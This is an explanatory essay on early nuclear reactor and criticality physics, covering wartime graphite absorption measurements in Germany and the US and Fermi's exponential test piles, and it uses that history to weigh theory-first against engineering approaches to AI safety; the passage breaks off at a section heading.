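# Theory and Safety Margin in Early Reactor and Criticality Work, and What the Record Says About AI

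## The question about AI and the physics of a chain reaction

A nuclear reactor sustains a chain reaction in uranium or plutonium at a chosen level. The physicists and engineers who built the first ones, in the United States during the Second World War, had a theory of the chain reaction that was broadly correct but had many gaps. They measured much of what they could not calculate, and for the rest they relied on spare capacity, distance from known limits, and devices that could stop the reaction quickly. Their successors did the same with larger machines, and this mostly worked, though some of the failures killed people.

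That record is now used as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. Developers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can read those numbers and tell what the system will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, hold the understanding-first position, which is that engineering and testing will not make superhuman AI safe unless somebody first has a theory of how it works. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they credit the safety of the first reactor to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who "had predicted the rules in advance". They say AI researchers are very far from that. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong, and that an unknown effect might then have left part of Chicago uninhabitable.

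According to the engineering position, testing, margin, layered safeguards and the correction of errors can make AI safe while the theory is still incomplete. Jakub Kraus, a journalist who reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), offers a version of this argument, suggesting that developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Kraus also doubts that there is a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to be fatal. Kraus leaves open whether the step-by-step approach will succeed and says only that the book has not ruled it out.

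Both sides can find support in the early nuclear work. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, records that Fermi's group predicted how their reactor would multiply neutrons. It also records that they built it with deliberate excess and took measurements throughout to avoid reaching the critical point by accident.

### Four things "understanding" can mean

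Knowing the physics of a chain reaction can mean knowing the governing law or also knowing the numbers in it. The law is that neutrons multiply by some factor in each generation, so their number grows or shrinks exponentially. Knowing this law is most of what Yudkowsky and Soares credit Fermi with. The law is the same for every reactor, but the factor depends on how strongly each material absorbs neutrons, which somebody has to measure.

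The behavior of a whole plant, with its coolant, pumps, valves, instruments and metals that change under radiation, follows in principle from the law and the numbers, but *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook* (Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan, 2019) describes the interaction between a reactor's power and its physical state as three-dimensional, non-linear and sensitive to initial conditions. Finally, the operators may not know what they are handling, and a designer's knowledge of a hazard does not help a technician who has never heard of it.

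It is easy to have some of these without the rest. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, understood fusion well enough to build a working weapon, but they assumed that one of its ingredients, lithium-7, was inert. The yield was three times what they expected. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives this example and a less noticed one in the other direction. The laborers who stacked Fermi's graphite bricks were high school dropouts waiting for the draft, and they did not need to know the physics because Fermi knew it and was in charge. A power plant that runs day and night for decades does not have someone like Fermi at the controls. Arguing straight from Fermi's grasp of the law to the safety of reactors in general therefore skips three steps.

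### Fission, moderators and the multiplication factor

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases heat, gamma rays and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The lighter nuclei, called fission products, are mostly radioactive.

Neutrons released by fission move fast, and fast neutrons are less likely than slow ones to split uranium-235. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material such as graphite, water or heavy water that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions. Neutrons slow down by colliding with nuclei, and they lose more speed when the nuclei are light. Boron is light enough to slow neutrons well, but it absorbs too many of them to be useful as a moderator.

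Physicists express the likelihood that a nucleus will absorb or scatter a neutron as a cross section. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters, or for weak absorbers the millibarn, a thousandth of that. Although a cross section has units of area, it is not the physical size of the nucleus. It varies with the speed of the neutron, sometimes steeply, and no simple rule gives its value for a new material.

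All of this affects one number, the multiplication factor k, which is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. (Textbooks often count neutrons instead, with the same result.) When k is 1, the reaction sustains itself at a constant level and the reactor is called critical, as every power reactor is in normal operation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

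The US Department of Energy training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* follows 1,000 neutrons through one generation in a critical reactor. A few cause fissions while still fast, which raises the number to 1,040. Then 140 leak out of the core, another 180 are absorbed as they slow down, and 100 of the slow ones leak out. The coolant, structure and other non-fuel materials absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the resulting fissions release 1,000 new neutrons. More than half of the neutrons are lost along the way, and k is 1 only because the fissions caused by the rest exactly replace the original 1,000.

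After n generations the number of neutrons is the starting number multiplied by k to the power n. Small departures from 1 soon tell:

| k | Neutrons at the start | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 366 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 1,000 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

How alarming the bottom row is depends on how long a generation lasts. In a reactor with a moderator, a neutron is typically absorbed about a ten-thousandth of a second after its release. If that time alone set the length of a generation, 1,000 generations would take a tenth of a second, and no operator or motor could keep up.

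### Delayed neutrons and the gap of 0.65%

Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons are released late. Nearly all neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave the splitting nucleus at once. But some fission products decay and release a neutron seconds to minutes after the fission. For uranium-235, these delayed neutrons make up about 0.65% of the total. The International Atomic Energy Agency's training text *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019) gives their average delay as about 12.6 seconds. Averaged over all neutrons, the delay is about 0.08 seconds (0.65% of 12.6 seconds), some 800 times the life of a prompt neutron. Delayed neutrons therefore determine how fast the whole reaction changes, as long as it cannot sustain itself without them.

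If β is the delayed share of neutrons, 0.0065, then prompt neutrons alone multiply by k × (1 − β) in each generation. In a reactor that is exactly critical, this factor is 0.9935, so the prompt chain would die away on its own, and the delayed neutrons make up the difference. As k rises, the factor rises too, and it reaches 1 when k = 1/(1 − β), or about 1.0065. The reactor is then prompt critical, meaning that the reaction sustains itself without delayed neutrons and power rises too fast for human control. Engineers usually state the distance from critical as reactivity, (k − 1)/k, which is exactly β at prompt critical.

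The figure is for uranium-235 and does not apply to every reactor. Plutonium-239 releases a much smaller share of its neutrons late, 0.21% in the IAEA table. A power reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium as it runs, which narrows the gap. In the agency's example, the delayed share for the whole core falls from 0.70% with fresh fuel to 0.54% at the end of the fuel's life.

Inside the gap, the rise in power is slow at first and then much less so. The agency's text works through the case of k = 1.0001, where power doubles about every seven minutes. With prompt neutrons alone it would double in 0.7 seconds. The same simplified formula gives the other rows here:

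| Reactivity above critical | Time for power to double |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.4 minutes |
| 0.1% | 38 seconds |
| 0.3% | 8 seconds |
| 0.6% | 0.6 seconds |

Just above 0.65%, the doubling time falls to hundredths of a second. Another IAEA training text calculates that, without delayed neutrons to slow the rise, power would increase by a factor of 2 × 10⁸⁶ in one second. The fuel would break apart long before power rose that far.

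Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize how narrow the gap is, and they have the size right. For the cases to come, it matters more that the gap is also narrow compared with the errors in the designers' numbers. If the non-fuel materials in the Department of Energy's 1,000-neutron example absorb 5% more strongly than the designers assumed, about 490 neutrons reach the fuel instead of 495, and k is 0.99. If those materials absorb 5% less strongly, about 500 reach the fuel and k is 1.01, well past prompt critical. A modest error in one entry can therefore mean either a reactor that will not start or one that nobody can control. Fermi's generation often had errors of that size in its numbers. They knew from the law that the gap existed and how wide it was, but they could not work out from it where the gap began in an actual stack of uranium and graphite.

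On the other hand, 0.65% is a wide margin if the controls move slowly. An operator who adds a hundredth of a percent at a time has minutes to watch the instruments and stop. The danger comes from anything that can add reactivity quickly. Bays and colleagues cite a control rod shooting out of the core and cold water rushing into it.

### Feedback

Cold water matters because the state of the reactor affects k. A feedback coefficient is the change in reactivity caused by a change in temperature, power or steam content. When power rises, negative feedback lowers reactivity and damps the rise, while positive feedback raises reactivity and amplifies it.

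Designers give most water-moderated reactors negative feedback by using slightly less water than would maximize k. When power goes up, the water warms and expands, leaving less of it between the fuel rods. Fewer neutrons slow down in time to cause fission, k falls, and the rise in power levels off. Boiling has the same effect more strongly because steam is much less dense than water. In one DOE example, each degree Fahrenheit of warming takes away 0.0082% of reactivity, so cooling the water by 5 degrees adds about 0.04% and speeds up the reaction.

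The RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, had positive feedback from steam. In an RBMK, graphite moderates (slows) the neutrons and water carries off heat. As the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* explains, water absorbs neutrons better than steam does. When some of the water boils, the graphite still slows neutrons, but the coolant absorbs fewer of them. Reactivity rises, which increases power and boils more water. A water-moderated reactor can have the same fault if its designers put in too much water, because warming the water then reduces absorption more than useful moderation.

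The speed of the feedback matters as well as its sign. Heat takes seconds to pass from the fuel to the water, too slow to counter a rise in power that takes hundredths of a second. The fuel itself warms immediately. As it does, its uranium-238 nuclei vibrate more and absorb neutrons over a wider range of speeds, an effect called Doppler broadening, and k falls at once. The IAEA notes that specially designed fuel allows operators of TRIGA research reactors to pulse them past prompt critical on purpose. The claim in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that a reactor explodes if it goes 0.65 percent further is therefore too simple. What happens beyond prompt critical depends on how far k rises and how fast the feedback lowers it.

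When feedback is not enough, a reactor needs an emergency shutdown, called a scram, usually done by inserting neutron absorbers. Fission power drops steeply at first, but then it cannot fall faster than by a factor of about 2.7 every 80 seconds, because fission products already in the fuel keep emitting delayed neutrons. Heat is the larger problem, because operators cannot stop the fission products from decaying. According to Bays and colleagues, the heat from this decay can amount to 6% of the power just before shutdown. In a plant that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts for the cooling system to remove.

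### Runaway reactors and bombs

Nuclear weapons also operate in the prompt critical regime, which has led to confusion about what a reactor can do. A weapon uses highly concentrated fissile material and fast neutrons, and is designed so that a vast number of fissions occur before the material flies apart. The fuel of an ordinary power reactor is mostly uranium-238, and its chain reaction depends on neutrons slowed by a moderator. If such a reactor runs away, the heat changes the feedback, boils the coolant and breaks up the fuel, and the reaction ends after releasing far less energy than a bomb.

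That can still wreck the building. Steam pressure, molten fuel and fire cause the damage, and escaping fission products cause the lasting harm. Yudkowsky and Soares write of the narrow margin between a reactor and "a nuclear explosion", but the accident they say would have happened under the Chicago stands is of this kind, with burning graphite and melted uranium.

The cases below run from the first measurements on graphite in 1940 to Fukushima in 2011. Four things matter in each case: what the people involved predicted, what they had to measure because they could not predict it, what their margins and safeguards covered, and what surprised them.

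## Measuring neutron absorption in graphite, and Germany's turn to heavy water

In 1940 nobody knew whether a reactor could run on natural uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Such a reactor is possible only because, with slow neutrons, a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times more likely to split than a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture the neutron. Reed (2020) gives this ratio in *Piles of piles*, a survey of the wartime reactors, which their builders called piles. By that ratio, about 58 of every 100 slow neutrons that natural uranium absorbs cause a fission, and at 2.5 neutrons per fission they produce about 145 new ones. This is a slight overestimate, because uranium-235 also captures some neutrons without splitting. The surplus has to cover the neutrons that leak out, the ones uranium-238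 captures before they slow down, and the ones the moderator absorbs.

Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for this. Heavy water, whose hydrogen is a heavier form called deuterium, absorbs very few, but at the start of the war nearly all of it came from one Norwegian plant that made about 20 liters a year. Graphite, a crystalline form of carbon, was sold by the ton, but physicists were unsure how many neutrons it absorbed.

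A carbon atom's absorption cross section is only about 3 millibarns, compared with 7.6 barns for an average atom of natural uranium. But slowing the neutrons takes a lot of carbon. One of Fermi's later test piles had about 150 carbon atoms for each uranium atom, going by the weights and spacing that Reed gives. In a pile like that, each extra millibarn in the graphite's absorption cross section lowers k by nearly 2%, almost three times the gap between critical and prompt critical.

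Small impurities can matter as much as the carbon itself, and boron is the worst of the common ones. Inside a graphite pile, one boron atom absorbs about as many neutrons as 200,000 carbon atoms. One boron atom in a million therefore adds about 0.6 millibarns to the graphite's average absorption cross section per atom.

German physicists worked out most of this early. Their program, informally called the Uranium Club, reported to the Army Ordnance Office. *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2025) translates the program's reports on carbon. In December 1939 the theorist Werner Heisenberg put carbon's absorption at 3 millibarns and warned that such estimates could be off by 50% or more. By February 1940 he doubted that pure carbon would work. That April, Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a pile of alternating uranium and carbon layers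 would stop multiplying neutrons if carbon's absorption reached 7.8 millibarns.

Georg Joos, at Göttingen, had meanwhile told the Army that boron was the most dangerous impurity and that one part in a million was just tolerable. His colleague Wilhelm Hanle found up to a hundred times that much in commercial graphite. Heating the graphite with a current of 300 amperes did not drive the boron out. Carbon they made from sugar contained less than one part in a million, and Joos proposed making a few kilograms for tests.

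### The graphite sphere at Heidelberg

Walther Bothe, an experimental physicist in Heidelberg, first measured neutron absorption in graphite in June 1940, using a 70-centimeter cube of uneven graphite. The result was encouraging, and Bothe thought that the absorption cross section of pure carbon might be even less than 3 millibarns. He recommended combining uranium oxide and carbon immediately. Hermann Schüler, who analyzed the impurities by spectroscopy (from the light that a heated sample gives off), found mainly calcium and could not detect any boron.

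For a better measurement, Bothe and Peter Jensen obtained electrographite, a grade used for electrodes and motor brushes, from Siemens Plania. They thought it was probably the purest carbon made in large quantities. In *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit*, a report of 20 January, Bothe and Jensen (1941) set out to find its diffusion length, L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread through a material before nuclei absorb them. The more strongly the material absorbs neutrons, the shorter L is.

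Bothe and Jensen built a sphere 110 centimeters across from tightly fitting graphite blocks and put a neutron source, radon with beryllium, at its center. They wrapped the sphere in a rubber cover and lowered it into a tank, so that at least 10 centimeters of water surrounded it. Neutrons escaped into the water, slowed down there, and drifted back into the graphite. Small detectors containing dysprosium, 6 and 50 centimeters from the center, became radioactive in proportion to the number of slow neutrons around them. Bothe and Jensen left the detectors in place overnight and measured their radioactivity the next day.

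Graphite slows neutrons too, so the detectors also registered many that had never reached the water. To separate the two groups, the physicists repeated the runs with a layer of cadmium around the sphere. Cadmium absorbs nearly all slow neutrons, so it kept out the ones returning from the water, and the difference between the runs gave their number. In graphite with no absorption, that number would be the same everywhere in the sphere. In real graphite it falls toward the center according to

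ρ(r) = (L/r) × sinh(r/L)

where r is the distance from the center and ρ is the density of these neutrons as a multiple of its value at the center. Bothe and Jensen found 1.36 ± 0.05 times as many at the outer detector as at the inner one, which gives L = 36 ± 2 centimeters. Heisenberg's 3 millibarns implied 61 centimeters and a ratio of only about 1.11. It was a difficult measurement. In one typical series, only about a sixth of the counts at the inner detector came from neutrons that had entered from the water.

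### From 36 centimeters to 9.2 millibarns

A slow neutron in graphite bounces from nucleus to nucleus until one of them absorbs it. How far it gets depends on how long it survives and also on how often it changes direction, so the step from L to an absorption cross section needs the scattering cross section as well. For a material that scatters far more than it absorbs, as carbon does, the relation is

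σ_a = 1 / (3N²σ_sL²)

where σ_a is the absorption cross section, σ_s the scattering cross section and N the number of atoms per cubic centimeter. The graphite had a density of 1.68 grams per cubic centimeter, so N was 8.42 × 10²². For σ_s Bothe and Jensen took 4 barns from Heisenberg's calculations. The result is

1 / (3 × (8.42 × 10²²)² × 4 × 10⁻²⁴ × 36²) = 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷ cm²

or 9.1 millibarns. Park and colleagues give 9.2, a difference no larger than the rounding in L can produce.

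The weak point was the value of 4 barns for σ_s. Physicists at Columbia University had measured 4.1 barns in 1935, and others at Cambridge had measured 4.8. The Germans used the Columbia value and rounded it down. A modern computer simulation of neutrons diffusing through graphite gives 4.93. Because σ_s is in the denominator, the higher value lowers the absorption from 9.2 millibarns to 9.2 × 4/4.93, or about 7.5. Park and colleagues also solved for L more precisely, getting 35.43 centimeters instead of the rounded 36, which raises the absorption to 7.7 millibarns.

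### The boron that left the ash

This figure is for Siemens graphite with all its impurities. Bothe and Jensen wanted the figure for carbon alone, since a manufacturer might remove the impurities but could not reduce the absorption by the carbon itself. They burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite in a platinum furnace, pressed the 3.3 grams of ash into a small disk and measured how many slow neutrons it absorbed. If impurities in the ash had caused all the absorption beyond Heisenberg's 3 millibarns, the disk should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed only 7%. This suggested that the ash accounted for about 1.7 millibarns of the graphite's absorption, leaving 7.5 ± 1 millibarns for the carbon.

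Höcker's limit of 7.8 lies inside that range of error, so the measured value alone did not rule graphite out, but it meant that even a pile of perfectly pure carbon would have almost no margin. Bothe and Jensen concluded that even mineral-free carbon made by the best known processes was hardly usable as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched in uranium-235.

Carbon accounts for only 3.15 of the 7.7 millibarns. Most of the rest was boron, and much of the boron had escaped when the graphite was burned. Bothe and Jensen had considered such losses, but they argued that an impurity that had survived the graphite furnace, at some 2,400°C, would not evaporate in a much cooler fire. That would be true of boron carbide, the compound in which most of the boron occurs. But at the temperature at which carbon turns to graphite, some of the boron carbide breaks down, and single boron atoms replace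 carbon atoms in the crystal. When the graphite burns, these atoms form oxides that escape as vapor. Park and colleagues say that chemists worked out this mechanism only in the 1950s. German chemists had announced discovering one of the oxides, boron monoxide, just three months before the experiment.

Schüler had also told Bothe that electrographite contained no detectable boron. The two checks agreed, but both were poor at detecting boron in particular.

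### The same puzzle at Columbia

The American program started with equal uncertainty. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working at Columbia without a regular post, chose graphite in July 1939 based on some simple calculations. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) told the government's new uranium committee that nobody could yet predict success with any assurance. In a memorandum to the parent company of a graphite maker, Szilard (1939) put the odds at fifty-fifty. The obvious first step was to buy about four tons of graphite and measure its neutron absorption. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that the committee promised money for this in October 1939 and delivered it the following spring.

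In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured graphite's neutron absorption cross section as 3.0 millibarns. This matched Heisenberg's estimate and is close to the modern value, so some historians say Fermi avoided Bothe's error. Park and colleagues think Fermi was lucky. The graphite was an ordinary commercial grade, probably from the United States Graphite Company (1939), which had quoted an ash content of 0.07%. When American physicists tested that grade again in 1942, they got 6.4 millibarns, more than twice as much.

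Fermi and Anderson had not allowed for boron, which should have made their figure too high, but their method also had an error in the opposite direction. They too used cadmium to pick out the slow neutrons. Cadmium also absorbs some faster neutrons, which carbon nuclei are less likely to absorb. Because Fermi and Anderson assumed that it absorbs only slow ones, the neutrons they counted as slow were faster on average than they believed, and the absorption came out too low. Park and colleagues call this explanation very likely, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

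The low figure helped keep the project going. Smyth records that it strengthened the case of those asking Washington for support. A result of 6.4 in April 1940 would have made graphite look almost as unpromising in New York as it did in Heidelberg nine months later.

Fermi encountered the missing boron at nearly the same time as Bothe. In December 1940 Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, had used spectroscopy to find 0.78 parts per million of boron in graphite from a smaller firm, Speer. In early January Fermi measured the ash of Speer graphite. The boron MacPherson found should have contributed 1.22 millibarns, but the ash accounted for only 0.53. Fermi was better placed than Bothe to notice the problem because he had a boron figure to compare with the ash.

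On 17 January Szilard suggested to MacPherson that boron oxide escapes as vapor when graphite burns, leaving perhaps a third of the boron behind. MacPherson replied that for theoretical reasons any such loss would be small, and that the question wasn't worth more work. He wrote this two days after Bothe and Jensen finished their report, and he was making the same mistake they had.

In February Szilard was still asking about boron. He asked the United States Graphite Company whether petroleum cokes differ much in boron content, and whether to start a long search for one nearly free of it. (Coke is the solid that remains after heating petroleum or coal without air, and manufacturers bake it into graphite.) Clement Rodden, a chemist at the U.S. Department of Commerce's National Bureau of Standards, told him that the bureau had considered removing boron with chlorine but had already begun on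 the burning method and would try that first. National Carbon answered that boron-free graphite would take "time consuming research of a magnitude that we do not consider desirable". Both the coke search and the chlorine method turned out to be good ideas, as Speer found a suitable coke and chlorine purification of graphite arrived in 1947.

### Keeping the carbon figure secret

Szilard had also wanted to keep the 1940 result from German readers. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion and called it absurd, but George Pegram, who headed the physics department, sided with Szilard and asked Fermi not to publish. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) writes that withholding the result may conceivably have changed the course of the war. German, Soviet, French and British physicists all neglected carbon as a moderator, and in his view Fermi and Anderson's measurement could have changed the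 direction of their work.

A firm result from Columbia would have given Bothe a strong reason to recheck his figure of 7.5 millibarns. But it would not have given Germany cleaner graphite, and Fermi and Anderson would have been publishing a figure that their own graphite did not justify. In 1942 a German compendium of neutron data printed carbon's absorption as 3 millibarns, mistakenly attributing Heisenberg's old estimate to Bothe. The German program did not return to graphite, but its members could look up Bothe's real figure, so this is weak evidence of how the program would have responded to a firm result from Columbia.

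### Cleaner coke from Pennsylvania

In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists from the American project, Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison, visited Speer's works in Pennsylvania. While looking for better electrodes, Speer had found that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall company was unusually crystalline and low in boron and other impurities. Hilberry and Allison asked the firm to leave out the coal-based coke and pitch it normally added, because these reintroduced impurities. The two physicists accepted that this change halved the yield.

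In May 1942 Fermi, by then in Chicago, tested a pile with the new graphite and got k = 0.995. Test piles like this were far too small to sustain a reaction, so the figure is for an imaginary pile with the same materials and spacing, so large that no neutrons leak out. Even in that pile the reaction would die down, but slightly purer materials would now be enough to raise k above 1.

Speer could not make the 250 tons of graphite the physicists needed, but National Carbon could, and the government gave the order the highest priority of the war. MacPherson, who had turned down further work on boron a year earlier, was one of three company scientists who worked to Fermi's specification. They raised the furnace temperature from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C and doubled the heating time, which boiled away most mineral impurities but not boron. They also machined the graphite dry and had the workers'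 clothes washed in boron-free soap. The company called the new grade AGOT. Park and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding the low-boron coke and one-third from purification. Reed reports that a test pile of uranium oxide and AGOT reached k = 1.039, and the graphite went into Chicago Pile-1.

Park and colleagues have recalculated the wartime measurements with modern cross sections:

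| Graphite | Absorption as measured in the war (millibarns) | Recalculated (millibarns) | Impurities, recalculated as parts per million of boron by mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon AGS/AGX | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite DCC | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon AGOT | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

All the wartime figures are about a fifth too high, because Fermi relied on the same Columbia scattering value as Bothe. The Americans also believed in 1942 that pure carbon has an absorption cross-section of 4.9 millibarns. This made AGOT look almost pure, but it contained nearly three times as much impurity as they thought. Neither error did them much harm. Errors common to every sample didn't change their ranking, so the Americans still picked the best graphite. Their measurements of k in a test pile didn't depend on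 how much of the absorption came from carbon and how much from boron.

### The Army's decision of February 1942

In April 1941, Hanle nearly showed that boron explained the high absorption Bothe had measured in graphite. His first analysis put the boron between 2 and 10 atoms per million, and he calculated that 9 would explain the whole difference between Bothe's 7.5 millibarns and Heisenberg's 3. He also noted that boron monoxide evaporates easily, which could explain why the ash absorbed so little. In March 1942 he narrowed the range to between 6 and 8. The Army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of these results directly.

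Hanle's analysis also provides a good test of Bothe and Jensen's experiment. Park and colleagues simulated pure carbon with Hanle's impurities added, 7 atoms of boron and 0.1 of cadmium per million. The carbon contributes 3.15 millibarns, the boron about 4.3 and the cadmium about 0.25, for a total of 7.7. The corrected diffusion measurement also gives 7.7. The two results agree to within 1%, although one came from counting neutrons and the other relied on measuring light from an electric arc. Bothe and Jensen measured their graphite well but attributed too much of its absorption to carbon.

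By this time the Army was losing interest for other reasons. On 5 December 1941, with German forces bogged down outside Moscow, Erich Schumann of the War Office wrote to the institutes that uranium research could continue only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. Army Ordnance then reviewed the whole program in a report dated 28 February 1942. The reviewers cited Bothe's value of 7.5 millibarns and wrote that it ruled out a carbon pile. They added that a later analysis had found some boron in the sample, so the true value was probably lower. They still rejected carbon, arguing that nobody could in practice make it any purer.

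That left heavy water, which had advantages. Höcker had calculated that carbon was about ten times worse than heavy water at multiplying neutrons with the same mass of uranium. The Norwegian plant had expanded to a ton a year, and the reviewers expected new processes in Germany to yield many times that. The first American heavy-water pile became critical in May 1944, which proved that the approach could work. But Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly interrupted the Norwegian supply, and the war ended before any German pile had sustained a chain reaction.

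### The dispute over "Bothe's mistake"

In 1947 Heisenberg attributed the rejection of graphite either to impurities or to gaps in the theory. Twenty years later he told an interviewer that Bothe's experiment was to blame, because the air between the graphite blocks had contained nitrogen, which absorbs neutrons. But Bothe's measurement agrees too closely with Hanle's for air to have had much effect. Heisenberg was also partly responsible for the error, since the scattering value of 4 barns came from his calculations. When Bothe published the experiment in 1944, he used 4.5 barns, the average of the Columbia and Cambridge values, and lowered the result for carbon to 6.4 millibarns. Park and colleagues estimate that with this scattering value and Hanle's value for boron, he would have got 5.0 millibarns, almost the same as the American figure.

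Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, judges the experiment more favorably, calling it well conceived and well executed, but holds that impurities corrupted the result. Reed considers the error crucial because it led the military administrators to give up graphite and set their program back irreparably. The published version of *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations*, by contrast, calls the decision "a rational consequence of material constraints and wartime priorities". Siemens graphite contained more boron than any grade Fermi considered, imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of every kind of coke.

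The Army's reviewers knew about the boron and expected the true absorption of carbon to be lower, so a false belief about carbon cannot be the whole reason for their decision. This supports Park and colleagues on an important point. Reed's account better fits the year before the review, because Bothe was urging a uranium and carbon assembly in June 1940 and nobody built one after January 1941.

It is less clear whether Germany could have obtained purer graphite. In 1947 Erich Höhne, a former director of the Siemens works, wrote to Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer electrographite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg agreed that this would probably have been possible if the authorities had taken enough interest. Park and colleagues suspect that Höhne meant heating the graphite to higher temperatures, which would not have removed the boron.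 They may be right, but the Army's claim that purer carbon was practically impossible rested on Joos's brief trial with an electric current and Bothe's remark about the Siemens product. National Carbon's staff had made much the same claim to Szilard in 1941, and by the end of 1942 they were shipping purer graphite by the ton, though they used a coke that Germany did not have.

Another possibility is that the Siemens graphite was good enough. Koester (1980), in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944*, calls Bothe and Jensen's work perfect and calculates that a reactor with their graphite was possible. Park and colleagues answer that such a reactor would have been too much larger than Chicago Pile-1 to be practical. A rough estimate suggests that both are right. Siemens graphite absorbed 3.6 millibarns more than AGOT. In the oxide test pile that reached a k of 1.039, this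 difference would have lowered k to about 0.97, so no pile of that kind could have worked at any size. Reed gives a k of about 1.09 for a pile with uranium metal in place of some of the oxide, and a similar loss would leave about 1.02. Such a pile could become critical only if it lost no more than about 2% of its neutrons through its surface, so it would have to be very large.

Fermi understood the law, as Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize, but he could not get carbon's neutron absorption from it, and neither side had the right value when Chicago Pile-1 started up. The Americans made up for this by comparing different graphites, finding a better raw material, and measuring k in uranium and graphite together. The Germans compared one measured number with one calculated limit. The two were so close that a 20% error could change the conclusion, and Höcker himself had warned that the carbon data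 were imprecise. The Germans gave up graphite without building a test pile that could have shown whether the comparison was sound.

Absorption also mattered for safety, because a pile that absorbs less than its builders expect becomes critical sooner. Between May and November 1942, better materials raised k in Fermi's oxide test piles from 0.995 to 1.039. This increase of 0.044 is almost seven times the gap between critical and prompt critical. A critical size calculated in the spring would have been badly wrong by the time Fermi's crew began stacking graphite.

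## Chicago Pile-1: finding the critical point before reaching it

By the autumn of 1942 Fermi's group had graphite good enough to build with. Small test piles showed that a large enough pile of their materials would sustain a reaction. Their estimate of how large it had to be turned out to be much too high, but they did not depend on it. Instead, they measured the pile, later called Chicago Pile-1, as they stacked it, and used the readings to work out where the critical point lay.

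### Exponential piles

A pile's uranium lumps form a regular pattern, or lattice, in the graphite. If k is below 1 for an infinitely large lattice, no pile of that kind will go critical at any size. Fermi therefore called enlarging a pile step by step without a good value for k "an expensive gamble" in *Neutronic Reactor* (1955), a patent application that he and Szilard had filed in 1944.

Fermi used small test piles, called exponential piles, to find k for the infinite lattice. Physicists placed a neutron source at the bottom of a pile and measured how the number of neutrons fell with height. Neutrons leaked out through the sides all the way up, so the number fell exponentially, by the same proportion with each equal step in height. Fissions in the uranium replaced some of the lost neutrons, so the decline was more gradual when k was higher.

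Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gave the results for the lattices that went into the Chicago pile. (This was a wartime report, which stayed secret until 1951.) The test columns were about 2.5 meters wide and 3 meters tall, with radium and beryllium near the base as the source. Indium foils at several heights served as detectors, as dysprosium had at Heidelberg. In a column of uranium oxide and AGOT, the low-boron graphite from National Carbon, the foil count fell from about 34,200 a minute near the bottom to 4,800 at a point 126 centimeters higher. After small corrections, this meant that the number of neutrons fell by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 64.5 centimeters. That distance is the relaxation length, b, and it gives k through

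k = 1 + M²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the width of the column, with a small allowance for neutrons that stray past the edge, and M is the migration length, a measure of how far neutrons get between release and absorption. With a = 256.9 centimeters and M² = 666 square centimeters, k comes to 1.039. Had k been exactly 1, b would have been 57.8 centimeters. The evidence that this lattice could sustain a reaction was therefore a difference of less than 7 centimeters.

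The group had too little purified uranium metal to fill a column. Instead, they replaced four oxide layers in the middle of a column with metal ones and compared the counts above and below the metal layers with those in an all-oxide column.

| Lattice | Relaxation length b (cm) | k for an infinite lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium oxide in Speer graphite | 62.7 | 1.032 |
| Uranium oxide in AGOT graphite | 64.5 | 1.039 |
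| Uranium metal in AGOT graphite | 71.1 | 1.07 |

An exponential pile shows the combined effect of all neutron gains and losses, so experimenters don't need accurate values for every nuclear constant, as Fermi pointed out in the patent.

The method was not precise enough for controlling a pile. An error of one centimeter in b changes k by 0.005. The patent gives a range of 650 to 750 for M² in uranium and graphite, and an error of 10% in M² changes k by 0.004. Neither error could have brought k down from 1.039 to 1, so the group could be confident that a big enough pile would work. But each was more than half the gap between critical and prompt critical.

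### Reading the pile as it grew

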